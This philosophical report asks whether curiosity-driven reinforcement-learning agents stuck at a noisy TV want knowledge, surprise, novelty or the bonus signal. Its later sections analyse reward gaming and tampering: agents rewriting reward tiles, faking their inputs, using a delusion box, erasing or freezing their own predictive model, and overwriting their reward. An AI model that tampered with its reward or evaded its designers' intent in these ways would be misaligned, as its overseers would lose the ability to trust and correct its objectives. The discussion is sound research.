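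De Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about reward in reinforcement learning. Reward both updates the agent's value estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise, but it is hard to find anything in people that does both. A signal that updates estimates should be simple and innate, like the response to high-calorie food or bodily harm, whereas what a person ultimately tries to achieve may be much more sophisticated, such as proving a theorem or raising happy children.

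One answer, nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals. On this view, science and love are only means of getting more of these signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Another answer identifies reward with achieving the goals that people acquire. But people seem to acquire new ultimate goals by learning, and this learning would already need a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

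De Font-Reaulx distinguishes what updates a value estimate from what the estimate is about. Reward signals update the estimate, but it is about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the signals are evidence of how much basic value something has. He compares this to seeing how far away an object is. Light from the object produces a signal in the retina, which updates the brain's representation of depth, but that representation is about the distance to the object rather than the retina.

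Other philosophers have compared desire to perception. McCormack (2023) describes "perceptualism", the view that a desire represents an action as good in a way analogous to perception. De Font-Reaulx instead compares perception to a signal that comes before the desire, and compares the desire itself to belief.

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* illustrates a similar idea with someone who tries escamoles, or ant larvae, for the first time. The person enjoys the taste and so comes to believe that escamoles are good. Other evidence can also change such a belief. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

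De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, so it doesn't have to exist outside the mind. He imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

### The formal model

In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never observes the true parameter, θ*. After each step it gets an observation o, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ. The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis about θ and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

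b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) · b(θ).

The agent estimates a state's value by averaging its value under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. If the true hypothesis, θ*, is among those the agent considers, and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the probabilities concentrate on θ* and the estimates converge to the true values.

The agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program could put the signal o in place of the reward when it calculates its error, and leave everything else as it was. If the program stores a separate estimate for each state, those estimates still converge to the true values as long as the signal is right on average:

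E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′).

A very noisy signal can still meet this condition, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over time. A signal fails the condition if its errors are biased in one direction. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for which basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. More experience would only make this agent more confident that sweets are valuable.

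### The television as misleading evidence

The television could mislead a curious agent the way sugar misleads someone who eats it. De Font-Reaulx's account is about biological reward signals, and this report extends it to curious agents. Suppose that the basic value of an observation is the part of its expected surprise that learning could still remove. This part is the relative entropy in the expected bonus. The rest of the bonus is the entropy of the transition, so the bonus is too high by that amount. Where nothing is random, the bonus is accurate evidence of basic value. At a television with eight equally likely channels, it is 3 bits too high at every press.

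The error would do no harm if it were the same everywhere. If every step in an endless maze had 1 bit of entropy, every value estimate at γ = 0.99 would be 100 bits too high, but the ranking of actions would stay the same. The agent gets stuck at the television because the television is noisier than its surroundings.

An ideal evidentialist agent could discover its mistake. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent confident that the coin-flip screen follows a pattern it could learn. If there is a pattern, the bonus should start to fall, so the agent gives each further full bonus a probability of one half. If the screen is random, every bonus is certain to be the full 1 bit. After ten full bonuses, the odds in favour of a pattern have dropped from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 114, and the agent's confidence is below 1 per cent. It would then leave the screen, whereas an ordinary agent would stay for the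 same bonuses.

De Font-Reaulx similarly compares reward signals that an agent manufactures for itself to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know what causes it. The case that the captured agent wants knowledge would be quite convincing if it were an evidentialist agent that had not yet worked out what was causing its reward signals.

### What the agent can represent

The agents that Burda and colleagues trained have no hypotheses about what is worth pursuing, so they have no probabilities for such hypotheses to revise. De Font-Reaulx treats standard reinforcement learning as a special case in which the reward is both the teaching signal and the target, and that seems to describe these agents correctly. If basic value is whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size, then the basic value in a standard curious agent is the bonus, together with any task reward.

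A defender of the knowledge reading could answer that a simple eye can give an animal information about distance even if the animal has no hypotheses about its retina. Similarly, the agent's value estimates might be about learning even though its program has no parameter θ. After all, the ordinary update rule converges without Bayes' rule.

But the agent's value estimates converge to any quantity that the signal matches on average, and at the television the bonus no longer matches the amount left to learn. Nagel cites Cameron Buckner's theory that a representation is about whatever it would indicate at the end of its most likely course of revision. In a maze with a television, the value estimates would end up indicating surprise or the bonus, so on Buckner's theory they are not about learning.

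Missing information doesn't fully explain the fixation. A traveller who learns that he is seeing a mirage stops walking towards it. In the random-source test, the agent's policy receives the information that the television is random, but the button would still give a standard curious agent the same bonus, so the learning algorithm would still raise the value of pressing it. The agent might even learn to look for signs of randomness, since they mark where the bonus never runs out. To make the agent leave, the engineers would have to change what the program rewards or how it uses the reward.

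### The comparison with simple animals

Simple animals fail to correct such errors too. Octopuses approach whatever falls into the water near them, including human hands, and Aristotle called them stupid for it. Nagel admits that people also get stuck flipping channels or playing pointless games. If wanting knowledge requires the ability to discount every misleading signal, hardly any creature wants it.

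This reply shows that the agent's failure to leave doesn't rule out a desire for knowledge, but it gives us no reason to think the agent has one. Our reason to attribute one to animals comes mostly from the rest of their behaviour and from the fact that surprise and learning go together in nature. Nagel points out that animals rarely have an easy way to produce random events, so they can pursue surprise all their lives and seldom meet anything like a noisy TV.

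Nagel also expects foresight to protect a surprise-seeking agent from fixating on noise. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023), a lecture handout, uses coin flips as an example of the small, short-term surprises that such an agent would learn to give up for larger ones later. Finding out how an object works, for instance, creates expectations that later events can violate. But if the corridor were the only alternative, a far-sighted agent would still stay at the coin-flip screen. It would leave for any place that gave more than 1 bit of surprise per step over the long run, whether that was a library or a television with more channels.

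Some artificial agents have a second model that predicts where the first will fail. Nagel suggests that this kind of self-knowledge could keep curiosity away from trivial random events, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. An accurate second model would predict a failure at every coin flip, so an agent that sought failures would keep returning to the coin.

Thirst has a further safeguard that the curiosity bonus lacks, because it responds to whether drinking has hydrated the body. Seawater wets the mouth just as fresh water does, but its salt raises the ion concentration that the forebrain neurons detect, so the animal soon feels thirsty again. The agent's bonus doesn't depend on whether its forward model has improved, so nothing similar happens after it presses the button.

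## The case that the agent wants surprise or novelty

The lack of a safeguard like the one behind thirst is a defect only if the agent wanted knowledge. On the surprise reading, the agent wants observations to which its model assigned low probability, and a noisy TV is an excellent source of them. The reward function rewards surprise, so each press of the button satisfies the desire. The agent has made no mistake, just as a prospector who digs up pyrite has made none if he wanted pyrite rather than gold.

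If the agent wants surprise, it will go to the television and stay there even after its model has learned the channel probabilities, because the channel changes still surprise it. If it wants knowledge, staying is an error that no amount of experience corrects. A desire for surprise explains why the agent stays without assuming any error, and also why it sometimes leaves the television for something even harder to predict.

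Surprise can also draw agents away from their task when there is no television. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tested several bonuses on a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Agents with no bonus earned an average return of 0.78. Adding Pathak and colleagues' bonus lowered this to 0.56, although results varied widely across the five runs. The researchers attribute the drop to the states near the lava, which are vivid and hard to predict, so the bonus attracted agents to places that killed them. An agent that wanted surprise would have been getting what it wanted, even as it did worse at the task.

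The surprise reading rules out some behaviour, so it avoids the objection that anything a well-trained agent does will count as getting what it wants. A surprise-seeker should prefer an eight-channel television, which gives 3 bits per press, to a coin-flip screen, which gives 1. It should also lose interest in a looping film, however spectacular, once its model has memorised it.

### How novelty differs from surprise

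The thousandth toss of a coin is a familiar event that can still be surprising, while a street someone has never visited can be new but unsurprising if they followed a good map there. Some programs measure both novelty and surprise. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) calculates novelty from a network's error in reconstructing the current image and surprise from a model's error in predicting the next state, then adds the two.

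The difference between surprise and novelty matters when an agent faces a noisy TV. Suppose a novelty-seeking agent gets a bonus of 1/√n for a picture or room it has encountered n times. It has pressed the button 1,000 times on a coin-flip screen and 1,000 times on a screen with fifty equally likely pictures, and it has passed through a corridor room 100 times.

| Place | Times the agent has seen each picture or room | Novelty bonus | Surprise under an accurate model (bits) |
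|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip screen | about 500 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Fifty-picture screen | about 20 | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| Corridor room | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

Both agents like the fifty-picture screen best. The surprise-seeker will always prefer the coin to the corridor, but the novelty-seeker prefers the corridor because it has seen both faces of the coin many times.

The novelty-seeker's interest in the fifty pictures fades as well. After 5,000 presses, each picture has appeared about 100 times, as often as the agent has passed through the room. If the agent then keeps going wherever the bonus is highest, the counts stay roughly level. In a maze of nine rooms with a fifty-picture screen, it would spend about 50 of every 59 steps at the screen, ignoring the time spent walking between rooms. An observer could easily mistake this for the surprise-seeker's fixation. But the novelty bonus keeps shrinking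 everywhere, so even a small task reward would eventually outweigh it, while the surprise-seeker's bonus stays at 5.6 bits.

Entropy also distinguishes the two desires. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes novelty bonuses as encouraging high entropy in the states an agent visits. An agent that tours nine rooms in a fixed order visits nine states equally often, which gives 3.2 bits of this entropy. Yet it can predict every next room, so it gets no surprise. At the coin-flip screen, the state entropy and the surprise are both 1 bit. An agent that wants novelty would therefore prefer the tour, while one that wants surprise would prefer the coin.

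### Random network distillation

Counting visits measures novelty only when states repeat exactly. In a video game, almost every frame differs slightly from every earlier frame, so almost every count is one. Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation to measure novelty without counting.

The method uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network trains on images the agent has seen and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

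r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor is given each picture and has to predict the target network's output for it, which is always the same for a given picture. A coin-flip screen shows only two pictures, so every press trains the predictor further on one of them. The bonus should therefore fall towards zero, even though the next face remains unpredictable.

Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the error tracks rarity. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros, representing familiar states, and one other digit, representing rare ones. The more examples of the other digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus spiked when an agent first handled a torch and rose less for rare events that had happened several times before. Agents trained on this bonus alone usually found more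 than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They did not keep repeating the actions that scored points, because those actions were no longer novel.

This bonus looks like a desire for novelty. It should protect an agent from a screen that repeats a few pictures, but it gives much less protection against one that never repeats a picture. On that screen, the predictor's error comes from a lack of similar training examples, which is what the bonus is supposed to reward.

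How long the error lasts depends on how far the predictor generalises. In the digit test, the error fell even for images the predictor had never seen, because they resembled images it had. If a predictor generalised in the same way across television pictures, its error could fall even for pictures that were strictly new. It could also generalise too far, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a drawback of the method, since the bonus disappears once the predictor has adapted well enough. So the bonus measures how unfamiliar an image is to one network, which can differ from how often the agent has encountered it.

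### Traps that agents trigger themselves

Researchers used to assume that random network distillation was safe from noise. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested this with noise that the agents' own actions triggered. It also tested ensembles, in which several forward models predict the next observation and the bonus is the variance among their predictions. If all the models have learned to predict the same average picture, their predictions agree, so random pictures should yield no bonus.

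One set of tests used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with mazes of four or six rooms. One action, which otherwise did nothing, replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. The researchers ran each method five times and counted the different states the agents visited. Without the noise, agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus explored more than agents with no bonus. With the noise, they visited far fewer states, and so did agents with random network distillation. Ensembles still explored well, as did agents with a corrected bonus that subtracts the noise the model expects.

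The researchers then added a television to *Space Invaders* and *Super Mario Bros.* and trained agents on the bonus alone. The television was an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. This time the noise trapped agents that used random network distillation, ensembles, raw-pixel prediction error and inverse-dynamics features. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the researchers also tried a screen of random pixels. All four methods failed again, and ensembles did considerably worse than they had with photographs.

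Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that random network distillation and ensembles fail when a trap contains a large number of novel states. An agent would have to press the button about five million times to see each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 100 times, far more than the fifty-picture screen would require. With random pixels, practically no picture ever recurs. Both a novelty-seeker and a surprise-seeker have good reason to stay at such a television. These results show that the traps work on more kinds of agents than people thought, but not which of the two desires an agent has.

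A trap already present in the Atari game *Bank Heist* comes closer to separating surprise from novelty. The player drives a getaway car through a series of mazes, robbing banks that move to random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would reappear nor when the dynamite would explode. The frames in this loop look much alike, so the loop should hold a surprise-seeker longer than a novelty-seeker. Most of the other methods avoided the trap, but they also didn't explore the mazes very well, so they may have avoided it for some other reason.

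The game's score was a misleading measure of how well the agent explored. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the trapped agent's score rose while the area it covered fell sharply. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned the agent points that its training ignored.

### A bonus for new kinds of surprise

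Le and colleagues tested random network distillation with a television that had an unlimited supply of new images. Their agents searched a three-dimensional maze for a red box worth a reward of 1. The agents carried the television with them, and each "watch TV" action showed them a new image of white noise.

The researchers compared the bonus at seven moments of an episode. Two showed noise, three showed ordinary walls, and two showed the red box. Random network distillation gave its highest bonus for noise, and agents trained with it did worse on the task than agents with no bonus. After four million training steps, agents with no bonus earned an average return of 0.85. Adding a memory to random network distillation raised its return by about 25 per cent, to 0.9, which implies that it earned roughly 0.72 without the memory.

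The memory is meant to interest the agent instead in what Le and colleagues call surprise novelty. Their program treats a surprise as the whole pattern of differences between a prediction and an observation, not just the size of the error. A second network tries to reconstruct this pattern using earlier surprises from the same episode, and the agent gets a bonus only to the extent that the reconstruction fails. Le and colleagues reason that "if a surprise repeats, it is no longer a surprise". That is false if surprise means negative log probability, because every toss of a fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise, however many tosses came before. But it sensibly describes an agent that wants new kinds of surprise and gets bored of old ones.

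Agents with the memory watched less television, though noise still gave them their highest bonus. The researchers also tried counting surprises instead of reconstructing them, which worked much worse. They suggest that the counter gave a high bonus for white noise every time, presumably because each burst of noise produced a surprise it had not counted before.

What a novelty-seeker wants therefore depends on what its program counts as a repeat. To people, one screen of static looks much like the next, but a program that compares individual pixels counts each one as new. What the agent wants also depends on how long the program remembers. *CIG* (2026) compares six exploration methods on MiniGrid tasks with and without a noisy TV, and one of the methods measures novelty only within the current episode. For an agent with such a memory, the coin-flip screen would lose its novelty during each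 episode and be new again in the next.

Researchers have proposed many other bonuses in the several years since the trapping experiments, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described reliable exploration near a noisy TV as an open problem.

### Surprise depends on the agent

Whether a picture is surprising depends on what the viewer expects. The lamp on a timer surprises the agent that watches it but not the engineer who has read the schedule. A desire for surprise is therefore partly about the agent, since it is satisfied when something happens that was improbable under the agent's model at the time. Similarly, someone who wants a detective novel to surprise them can no longer get what they want once a friend reveals the murderer, even though the book is the same.

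A simple program could have this desire without having a concept of itself. An animal can be thirsty without a concept of its own body, even though what it needs is water in that particular body. The bonus likewise depends on the agent's own predictions, whether or not anything in the agent represents them as its own.

The model also affects the size of the bonus for a given event. Most programs use squared error, which measures how far an observation is from the model's best guess. Suppose one screen turns black or white at random, and another shows one of eight nearly identical shades of grey at random. The grey screen has higher entropy, at 3 bits against 1. But if black is 0, white is 1 and the greys are evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.55, the squared error on the black-and-white screen is more than 200 times larger. An agent with a squared-error bonus would therefore choose the black-and-white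 screen. It wants large errors, which are surprising by the standard of its own simple model, regardless of how many outcomes were possible.

Novelty also depends on the agent, but through its past. Erasing a forward model makes a familiar corridor surprising again, but the agent has still visited it. An agent that wanted to see new places would therefore have no reason to erase its memory. In random network distillation, however, the bonus depends on the past only through the predictor's weights, so resetting them would bring the bonus back in every old room. If the agent wants what the bonus rewards, it wants places that seem unfamiliar, and losing its memory would help satisfy that desire.

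### Can an agent want what its model removes?

The surprise reading is coherent even though training steadily reduces the forward model's surprise, because the policy and the model are separate parts of the program and training pushes them in opposite directions. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to choose actions with high expected surprise, and it adjusts the model to lower the expected surprise of the actions chosen. Burda and colleagues call this an adversarial dynamic. In a corridor, the model eventually learns to predict what comes next, and the policy moves on. The model can never learn to predict the television, so the policy stays there unless somewhere else offers more surprise.

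The surprise-seeker needs this opposition to explore, because it moves on as the model learns to predict each place and the surprise there falls. If engineers froze the model after the agent's first visit to the corridor in the earlier example, the corridor would keep giving 4 bits of surprise per visit, and the agent would never need to look elsewhere.

If the agent's desires belong to whatever its rewards reinforce, as the reward theory suggests, then the desire for surprise belongs to the policy. The model's error trains the model, but it reinforces actions only through the bonus. Engineers can reverse what the policy is trained to pursue without changing the model's training. Le and colleagues mention programs that reward an agent for finding familiar states, which can be useful when the environment is unstable. Such a program can still train its model to predict as well as possible,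 but its policy leads the agent to places where the predictions succeed.

Even if the agent is the whole program, and so aims both to predict accurately and to be surprised, its desire is not incoherent. A reader of detective novels may try hard to identify the murderer and hope to be wrong. The reader can't predict the ending correctly and also be surprised by it. The agent avoids this problem because it can expect to be surprised without knowing what the surprise will be. At the coin-flip screen, its value function can correctly estimate that the next press will bring 1 bit of surprise, while its forward model still gives each face a probability of one half.

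## The case that the agent wants the bonus signal, and whether that is wireheading

An agent that wants the bonus signal needs only a high number from its own program, whether the number comes from a coin flip, an unexplored corridor or a programming error. Nothing surprising has to happen, as it would for an agent that wants surprise. On this reading, the television matters to the agent only because it keeps the number high.

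### The policy receives only a number

Pathak and colleagues describe their agent as two subsystems, a generator that produces the curiosity reward and a policy that chooses actions to maximise it. The generator passes only a number to the policy. Suppose an agent has settled at the coin-flip screen, and engineers replace the generator with a line of code that adds 1 for every press. The reward no longer depends on surprise, but the policy gets the same training as before.

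The signal reading also explains how the agent trades surprise against its task, since the policy learns from the sum of bonus and task reward. If the agent had separate desires for surprise and for the exit, we would need to know how much surprise makes up for missing the exit. The only thing in the program that sets this amount is the scale the engineers chose for the bonus.

This rate can change during training. To help the value function learn, Burda and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of how widely the discounted return varied, then trained the policy on the rescaled rewards. Two equally surprising events can therefore bring different rewards if one happens early in training and the other late.

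The case is strongest for an agent that understands its own workings. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a simple agent may only associate reward with the actions that earned it, but that a smarter one could notice that every success put a high value in the same location in the computer's memory. A curious agent that noticed this would see that corridors and coin flips had been rewarding for the same reason, and that it would need neither if it could write to that location itself.

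These arguments would also imply, though, that a chess program wants the same thing as a curious agent, since it too learns from a number. The two would differ only in their beliefs about how to get it. But the agents that Burda and colleagues trained had no beliefs about where the bonus came from, since their policy never used the forward model.

The fact that the policy receives only a number also doesn't show that the agent wants that number. De Font-Reaulx holds that reward signals are only evidence of value, and that a rational agent would discount a signal it knew it had manufactured.

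### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some AI-safety researchers argue that reward shapes an agent without becoming the agent's goal. When a button press brings a bonus, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the press. One of these might respond to the shape of the television, and another to being in a certain room. If none of them represented the bonus, the update cannot strengthen a tendency to pursue it.

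This objection is aimed at policy-gradient methods, which use reward to adjust the policy directly. It applies to the agents in the maze because Burda and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimisation, which is a policy-gradient method.

Training selects for anything that always comes with reward as strongly as it selects for collecting reward, and in the maze surprise always came with the bonus. A defender of the signal reading might point out that training selects policies for collecting reward, but this doesn't show that the agent wants the bonus rather than surprise. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim in life.

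Another answer relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. These theorems usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that has never pulled a lever that gives a free bonus hasn't met this condition, so the theorems don't imply that it will look for the lever. They do help explain why an agent stays at a television it has already tried. But they only predict behavior, and an agent that wanted surprise rather than the bonus would behave the same way.

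The objection is also a problem for the surprise reading. If the policy represents neither the bonus nor surprise, training has strengthened its responses to televisions and buttons, not a tendency to pursue either the bonus or surprise. Someone who thinks the agent wants surprise has to find that desire in the reward function, as the reward theory of desire does, and not in the computations that select the agent's actions.

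### When a planning agent would want its reward

An agent that plans could more easily come to want its reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers agents that plan their actions with a learned model of the world. It divides such an agent into a planner that acts on its desires and a simple process that edits those desires. When something brings more reward than the planner's desires implied, the process makes whatever the planner was thinking about more desirable. The process doesn't understand the world, so it assigns credit by crude rules.

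On this account, the agent comes to want its reward signal only if its model of the world includes the signal and the editing process gives the signal some of the credit. Other things will usually share that credit, so the essay predicts a weak drive towards wireheading that competes with the agent's other desires. It suggests that people are similar, in that most want to feel good but also care about other things.

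The standard forward model doesn't include the bonus signal, because it predicts images and the bonus doesn't appear in them. If engineers displayed the bonus in a corner of the screen, as a video game displays the score, the model could learn to predict it. An agent that planned with this model could then start to want a high reading.

Schmidhuber's first design of 1991 comes closer to this, because its controller sought to activate a unit that estimated the world model's error. If the unit overestimated the error somewhere, the controller would go there and find less error than estimated. Training would then correct the unit's estimate, so the attraction should fade.

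An agent that already wants something else may have a reason not to acquire a desire for reward. Suppose an agent wants to see new places and understands how its training works. It can predict that pulling a free-bonus lever a few times would make it want the lever and stop travelling. It should leave the lever alone for the same reason that someone who loves their work might refuse to try heroin.

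Engineers could also build a planner whose only criterion is total future reward. It would pull the lever as soon as it knew what the lever did, because it would have no other aim to protect. The signal reading is correct for this kind of agent, which researchers have used to study wireheading.

### Rats and the delusion box

Wireheading gets its name from electrodes in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of their brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the rats as quickly becoming so addicted to pressing the button that they forgot to eat and sleep.

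In their title, Olds and Milner call the effect "positive reinforcement", which means only that the current made the rats repeat what they had done. The term doesn't settle whether the rats enjoyed or wanted the current. But the case has both features of wireheading. The rats acted on the mechanism that produces reward signals, and got the signals without the food or other benefit that normally comes first.

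*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the delusion box, that can change an agent's observations before the agent receives them. The agent writes the box's program. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use the box, and they argue for their answers but don't always prove them fully.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it expects an average reward of 0.5, that threshold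 is about 67 per cent.

A goal-seeking agent would use the box to show itself observations in which it had reached its goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can't learn much from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box consistently.

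This result offers only limited reassurance about curious agents, because Ring and Orseau's environments contain no noise. Each hypothesis is a program that gives a definite observation for every sequence of actions, so an observation the agent failed to predict always eliminates some hypotheses. Their knowledge-seeker tries to make its history of observations as improbable as it can. In an environment with real randomness, such an agent would seek surprise instead of knowledge. If its delusion box could flip coins, the agent would get 1 bit of surprise at every step and learn nothing, as it would from a noisy TV that filled its view. The television that Mavor-Parker and colleagues added to two video games came close to this.

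### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from what they call gaming. An agent games a reward function when it gets reward that the designers did not intend, and tampers when it improperly influences the process that produces the reward.

"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" illustrates tampering with the reward function using a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two tiles control whether the program adds or subtracts a point for each kind of object. An agent that maximises its observed reward will step on the tiles until both kinds earn points, and then push them all into the goal area.

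In another version, the agent can tamper with the function's input. It steps on a tile that adds a fake diamond to its field of view, like a small picture taped to its camera lens. Once fake diamonds cover its whole view, it goes to the goal area, and the unchanged reward function gives it the maximum reward.

An agent can game a reward function without either kind of interference. If the function mistakenly gives a high reward in some state, the agent can just go there. Fixation on a noisy TV looks like a case of this. The bonus rewards irreducible noise, which its designers did not want, and the agent gets that reward without changing how the bonus is calculated.

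Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. In the maze experiment, the television was inside the simulated maze, but the agent had no direct way to alter the forward model behind its bonus because that model was outside the maze.

However, Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent's states, actions and rewards are not enough to show whether it has tampered. Stepping on the two tiles in the grid world counts as tampering only if someone has specified that the tiles are part of the reward function and that the agent should stay off them. Likewise, we have to specify what the bonus is supposed to track before we can decide whether the television is a case of wireheading.

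### Noise found, noise made and a damaged predictor

An agent may find noise that is already in its environment, such as leaves moving in the wind, and get a bonus for watching because its model fails to predict them. If the bonus tracks surprise, it is accurate, and the agent is not wireheading. If the bonus is supposed to track learning, it is misleading here, but the agent has not altered the mechanism that produces it.

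An agent may also create noise through its own actions, as it does when it presses the television's button. Burda and colleagues saw this happen by accident in the video game Pong, with curiosity-driven players controlling both paddles. The players learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator, the program running the game, began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to them. This noise didn't help the players, because the colour changes crashed the policy.

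Noise that the agent makes is as surprising as noise it finds, so the bonus measures surprise equally accurately in both cases. If the bonus is meant to track learning, though, pressing the button looks more like wireheading than watching leaves does. Everitt and colleagues count putting a picture in front of a camera as input tampering if it gives the reward function false information about the state of the task. An agent that fills its view with random pictures might similarly give the bonus false information about how much there is to learn.

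The agent could instead interfere with its own predictive model. Suppose the corridor gives 4 bits on the first visit and half as much on each visit as on the one before, and the agent starts with an untrained model and a discount factor of 0.99. If it leaves the model alone, its best plan is to walk the corridor a few times and then move to the coin-flip screen, for a return of about 104 bits. If it can erase the model after each walk, it can alternate between walking and erasing, for a return of about 201 bits. If it can spend one step stopping the model from learning, the corridor then gives 4 bits at every step, for a return of 396 bits.

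Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. By that definition, an agent in this position has an instrumental goal to keep its model ignorant. A limited search found no published experiment in which a curiosity-driven agent manipulated its own predictor, and in the usual set-up the agent has no action that does this directly.

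| What the agent does | If the bonus should track surprise | If the bonus should track learning |
|---|---|---|
| Watches noise it has found | Not wireheading | Exploits a flaw |
| Makes noise with a button | Not wireheading | Resembles input tampering |
| Erases its model or stops it learning | Disputable | Wireheading |
| Overwrites the bonus | Wireheading | Wireheading |

If the agent wants the bonus signal itself, no reward is false by its own standards. Even when it overwrites the bonus, it gets the high number it wants. We can still call this wireheading if we mean that the signal no longer tracks what the designers intended. But the agent hasn't deceived itself or settled for a substitute, as it would have if it wanted surprise or knowledge.

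### A reward that depends on the agent's own model

The third row of the table is disputable because the agent's surprise depends on its model, which is also part of the mechanism that measures surprise. Erasing the model raises both the agent's surprise at the corridor and the bonus for it, so the signal isn't false. Most measuring devices are separate from what they measure. Someone who breathes on a thermometer, for example, raises the reading without warming the room, so the reading is wrong.

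A curious agent changes its own reward function all the time, because each walk down a corridor trains the model and so reduces the reward for the next one. The designers intend this, so a change to the reward function can count as tampering only if they assumed the agent would not make it.

Forgetting is harder to classify than walking, which is clearly allowed, or editing the model's code, which clearly is not. Neural networks often lose some of what they have learned when they train on something else. An agent could therefore stay away from a corridor until its model had forgotten it, then go back and be surprised again. The agent would only have walked around, but the result would be much the same as if it had erased its model.

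A standard remedy for wireheading is also less useful here. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the environment and not directly on its observations. An agent that wants diamonds would then gain nothing from fake diamonds on its lens once its model had identified them as fakes. But a curious agent's reward increases with its model's prediction error. It can't rely on an accurate model to protect that reward, because it can get more by making the model less accurate.

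Everitt and colleagues analyse a related problem in agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. Such an agent can evaluate its plans by its current predictive model, even though it will use a different model later. It may have a reason to preserve its current model if it takes the later change into account, but it has no reason to influence the model if it plans as though the change would not happen.

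Everitt and colleagues leave goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, but the same reasoning seems to apply to curiosity. According to the agent's current model, the corridor will give 4 bits on every visit. The agent can predict that it will leave for the coin-flip screen once its model has learned the corridor, but its current model rates the screen at only 1 bit. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to stop its model from learning. Trying to prevent one kind of tampering would then encourage another, unless the engineers also made the agent ignore the change in its model.

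### Where the agent ends

Whether damaging the predictor counts as wireheading also depends on whether the predictor is part of the agent. Butlin discusses a similar question about people in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward as an input from its environment. People and other animals instead perceive things such as food and then generate reward signals internally. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concluded that the reinforcement-learning agent corresponds to something inside the animal, not to the whole animal.

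If the curious agent is only its policy, then the forward model is part of its environment. Erasing the model changes that environment, much like opening a door to reach a new room, and the bonus is all the agent receives from the calculation. Drawing the boundary here favours the view that the agent wants the bonus signal, and it also makes wireheading look like an ordinary way to succeed. As Butlin notes, Barto's view implies that brain stimulation could produce a life high in reward.

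If the agent is the whole program, the forward model's predictions belong to the agent, and erasing them makes it more ignorant. The bonus is then one of the agent's internal responses to what it observes. Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable. On this account, the reward signal helps a person to value food or company but is not what they value. Applied to the whole program, this description suggests that the agent wants surprise rather than the bonus.

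Pathak and colleagues count both the reward generator and the policy as parts of the agent, which suggests the wider boundary. That is only a way of describing the program, and the code would run the same way if they had called the generator part of the environment. But the wider boundary fits better with how we talk about animals, since we say that a rat wanted food, not that one part of its brain wanted a signal from another.

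Even with this boundary, an agent that erases its model differs from a rat with an electrode. The electrode produces the signal without anything the rat would normally find rewarding. The agent still has to walk down the corridor, which really is unfamiliar to the model it now has. If it wants surprise, it is more like someone who deliberately forgets a favourite detective novel to enjoy the ending again.

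## Compulsion or rational pursuit of a badly specified desire

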